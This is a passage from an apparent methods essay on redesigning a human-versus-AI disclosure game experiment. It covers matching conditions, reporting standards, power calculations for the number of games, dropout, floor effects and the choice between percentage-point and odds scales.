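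A correlation between memory and winning would be weak evidence by itself, because people who do well on memory tests may also read instructions more carefully. Stronger evidence would be if people with low memory scores gained the most from the table and those with high scores gained little.

With 80 per cent power, finding a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85 people if both measures are precise. But 3.2 games measure a person's skill imprecisely. If the same person's results in different games correlate at 0.4, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.25, and the study would need about 126 people.

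### What to match and what to report

Kang and colleagues also examined the reports that introduced 101 tests for models that read images. Just over half gave no human score, and another 28 per cent gave one without stating how many people it came from. Only one mentioned a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state the number of human participants and any important differences between the human and AI tests.

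Moore and colleagues report most of these details, which makes it possible to see where the two sides differed:

| | In the original experiment | In the new one |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Same rules, plus a reply format for models | Example game for both or for neither |
| Practice | Up to five games for people, with no record of earlier games for models | Same number of earlier games for both, or first games only |
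| Incentives | A dollar per win, also mentioned to models | Same wording, with people's actual earnings |
| Time and aids | At least five seconds per turn for people | Time used, notes and any use of a chatbot |
| Message length | People could not exceed 300 characters, but the system cut off models' longer messages | Models rewrite any message that is too long |
| Exclusions | Unfinished, very brief or very fast games | Results with and without exclusions, and dropouts in each version |
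| People | Experienced Prolific users in the United States | Same source for every version, with age and education |
| Models | Named models from 2024 and early 2025, and later o3 from April 2025 | Exact version and date, full prompt, settings and reasoning budget |

The difference in message length may have affected the main result. Questions often come at the end of a message, the part the system cut off. In a published HIDDEN game, two of o1-preview's eight messages break off mid-question. These cutoffs can't explain why it asked so little in its opening messages, but some of its later questions may never have reached the target.

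A harder version of the game may cause more people to quit. If those who struggle most with the added load quit, the remaining players will be better than average, and the load will look less harmful than it is. The researchers should therefore count everyone they assigned to a version and, in at least one analysis, treat unfinished games as losses.

People may also lose because they misunderstand the task. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, asked 117 people to answer questions from nine AI benchmarks and found that participants agreed with the official answer only 69.7 per cent of the time on average. They warn that such disagreement can come from real uncertainty about the answer or from different readings of the question. Asking participants a few questions about the rules before the first MindGames round would help separate these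 causes.

Cowley and colleagues recommend a small pilot study, easy trials that anyone paying attention should get right, and a questionnaire about mental effort. In MindGames, the easy trials could be games that the player can win with a single obvious disclosure. The questionnaire would check whether the aids made the game feel less demanding, since a confusing table would be a poor test of memory support.

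People and AI models could do the experiment through the same program, which would keep the materials the same. *CogGym* (2026) takes this approach by converting experiments from more than 30 laboratories into a shared format that researchers can give to AI models and to new online participants. A shared format does not make the demands equal, because people still have to read a screen.

### How many games?

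Suppose that an aid raises people's success in REVEALED from p₁ to p₂. If games are independent, the number needed in each group is:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. For a rise from 22 to 40 per cent, the formula gives 103 games per group.

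Games by the same person are not independent, because good players tend to keep winning. If each person plays m games and their results correlate at ρ, the required number of games is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 3.2 games each and a correlation of 0.4, the multiplier is 1.88, which raises the requirement from 103 games to 193. A correlation of 0.4 would mean that someone who had won one game had a 53 per cent chance of winning another, compared with 13 per cent for someone who had lost. The correlation of 0.4 is an assumption, but the public data from the original study could provide a better estimate.

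The next table shows the requirement for other effects, including the range estimated earlier from studies of memory load.

| Success with the aid, up from 22% | Games per group if independent | Games per group with correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | about 6,950 | about 13,060 |
| 34% | 219 | 411 |
| 40% | 103 | 193 |
| 54% | 35 | 66 |
| 78% | 12 | 22 |

A small study could therefore test the claim that memory explains the whole gap with o1-preview, but no affordable study could detect a gain of two points. Detecting a rise to 40 per cent would take about 121 people across two groups, close to the original 124. A sensible first step would be to compare a group given the calculator with a group given no aid, both in REVEALED. The calculator removes the most work, so if it made no difference, there would be less reason to pay for tests of the weaker aids.

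If each person played both with and without an aid, the comparison would need only about 62 games in each version, because differences between people would largely cancel out. But someone who discovers a winning method with the calculator can use that method in the next game without it, which would hide the calculator's benefit.

Moore and colleagues suspect that the panel would help people if they had less to remember. A test of this would compare how much an aid helps in REVEALED and in HIDDEN, and detecting an interaction like this takes many more games. If the aid raised the rate in REVEALED from 22 to 40 per cent and left HIDDEN at 29 per cent, each of the four groups would need about 200 games, or 375 with the same correlation. The larger figure means 1,500 games and about 470 people in total. If the aid also raised HIDDEN by nine points, the experiment would need roughly four times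 as many games.

The correlation also weakens the original finding, because the statistical model in the 2025 paper allowed for differences between cover stories but not between players. With a correlation of 0.4, people's 11-point lead over o1-preview in HIDDEN falls from about 2.6 standard errors to about 2.1, which is still significant. The follow-up allowed for differences between players, and people's lead over o3 remained very clear.

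### Scores near the floor

A low score has little room to fall, which can hide an effect. In a memory experiment in *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning*, 9 of the 20 people tested a week after studying the material only twice scored zero. The paper acknowledges that this may have concealed faster forgetting in people who had studied less. MindGames has the same problem, since added load can't lower the score of someone who already loses every game.

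The choice of scale can also create or remove an interaction. Suppose that a cap on reasoning halves o3's odds of winning, meaning its wins divided by its losses:

| | Without the cap | With the cap | Change in points | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVEALED | 65% | 48% | −17 | Halved |
| HIDDEN | 6% | 3% | −3 | Halved |

The cap does much more harm in REVEALED when measured in percentage points, but equal harm in both conditions when measured in odds. Even a cap that destroyed all of o3's ability in HIDDEN could lower its win rate there by at most six points, and probably less, because random disclosure sometimes wins.

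Neither scale is automatically right. Garcia Marques et al. (2014) explain that an apparent interaction may come from a curved relationship between the ability and the score. For example, suppose that a win takes four correct decisions, as in the earlier simplification, and that an aid makes everyone ten percentage points more accurate on each decision. Players who start at 69 per cent accuracy would go from winning 23 per cent of games to 39 per cent, while players who start at 50 per cent would go from 6 to 13 per cent. The stronger players' win rate would rise more than twice as much, even though both groups' decisions improved equally. Each group's odds of winning would roughly double.

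The problem is widespread. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* notes that it affects yes-or-no outcomes, such as winning or losing a game. *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* urges caution with percentages of items correctly recalled.

Some interactions do not depend on the scale. In the original study, people beat o1-preview in HIDDEN and lost to it in REVEALED. No rescaling that preserves the order of scores can remove this reversal. In a less dramatic case from Kang and colleagues, seeing the question first raised people's accuracy by 5.2 points with unlimited viewing and by 1.8 points with only a glimpse. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 36 and 9 per cent, so seeing the question first helped more with unlimited viewing on both scales.

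Before collecting data for the new experiment, the researchers should choose one of the two scales, and they should report the results on both. Easier games would raise scores above the floor, and counting correct disclosure decisions would detect improvements too small to turn a loss into a win. That count needs care in HIDDEN, because a player who discloses nothing still gets credit for withholding both ruinous facts.
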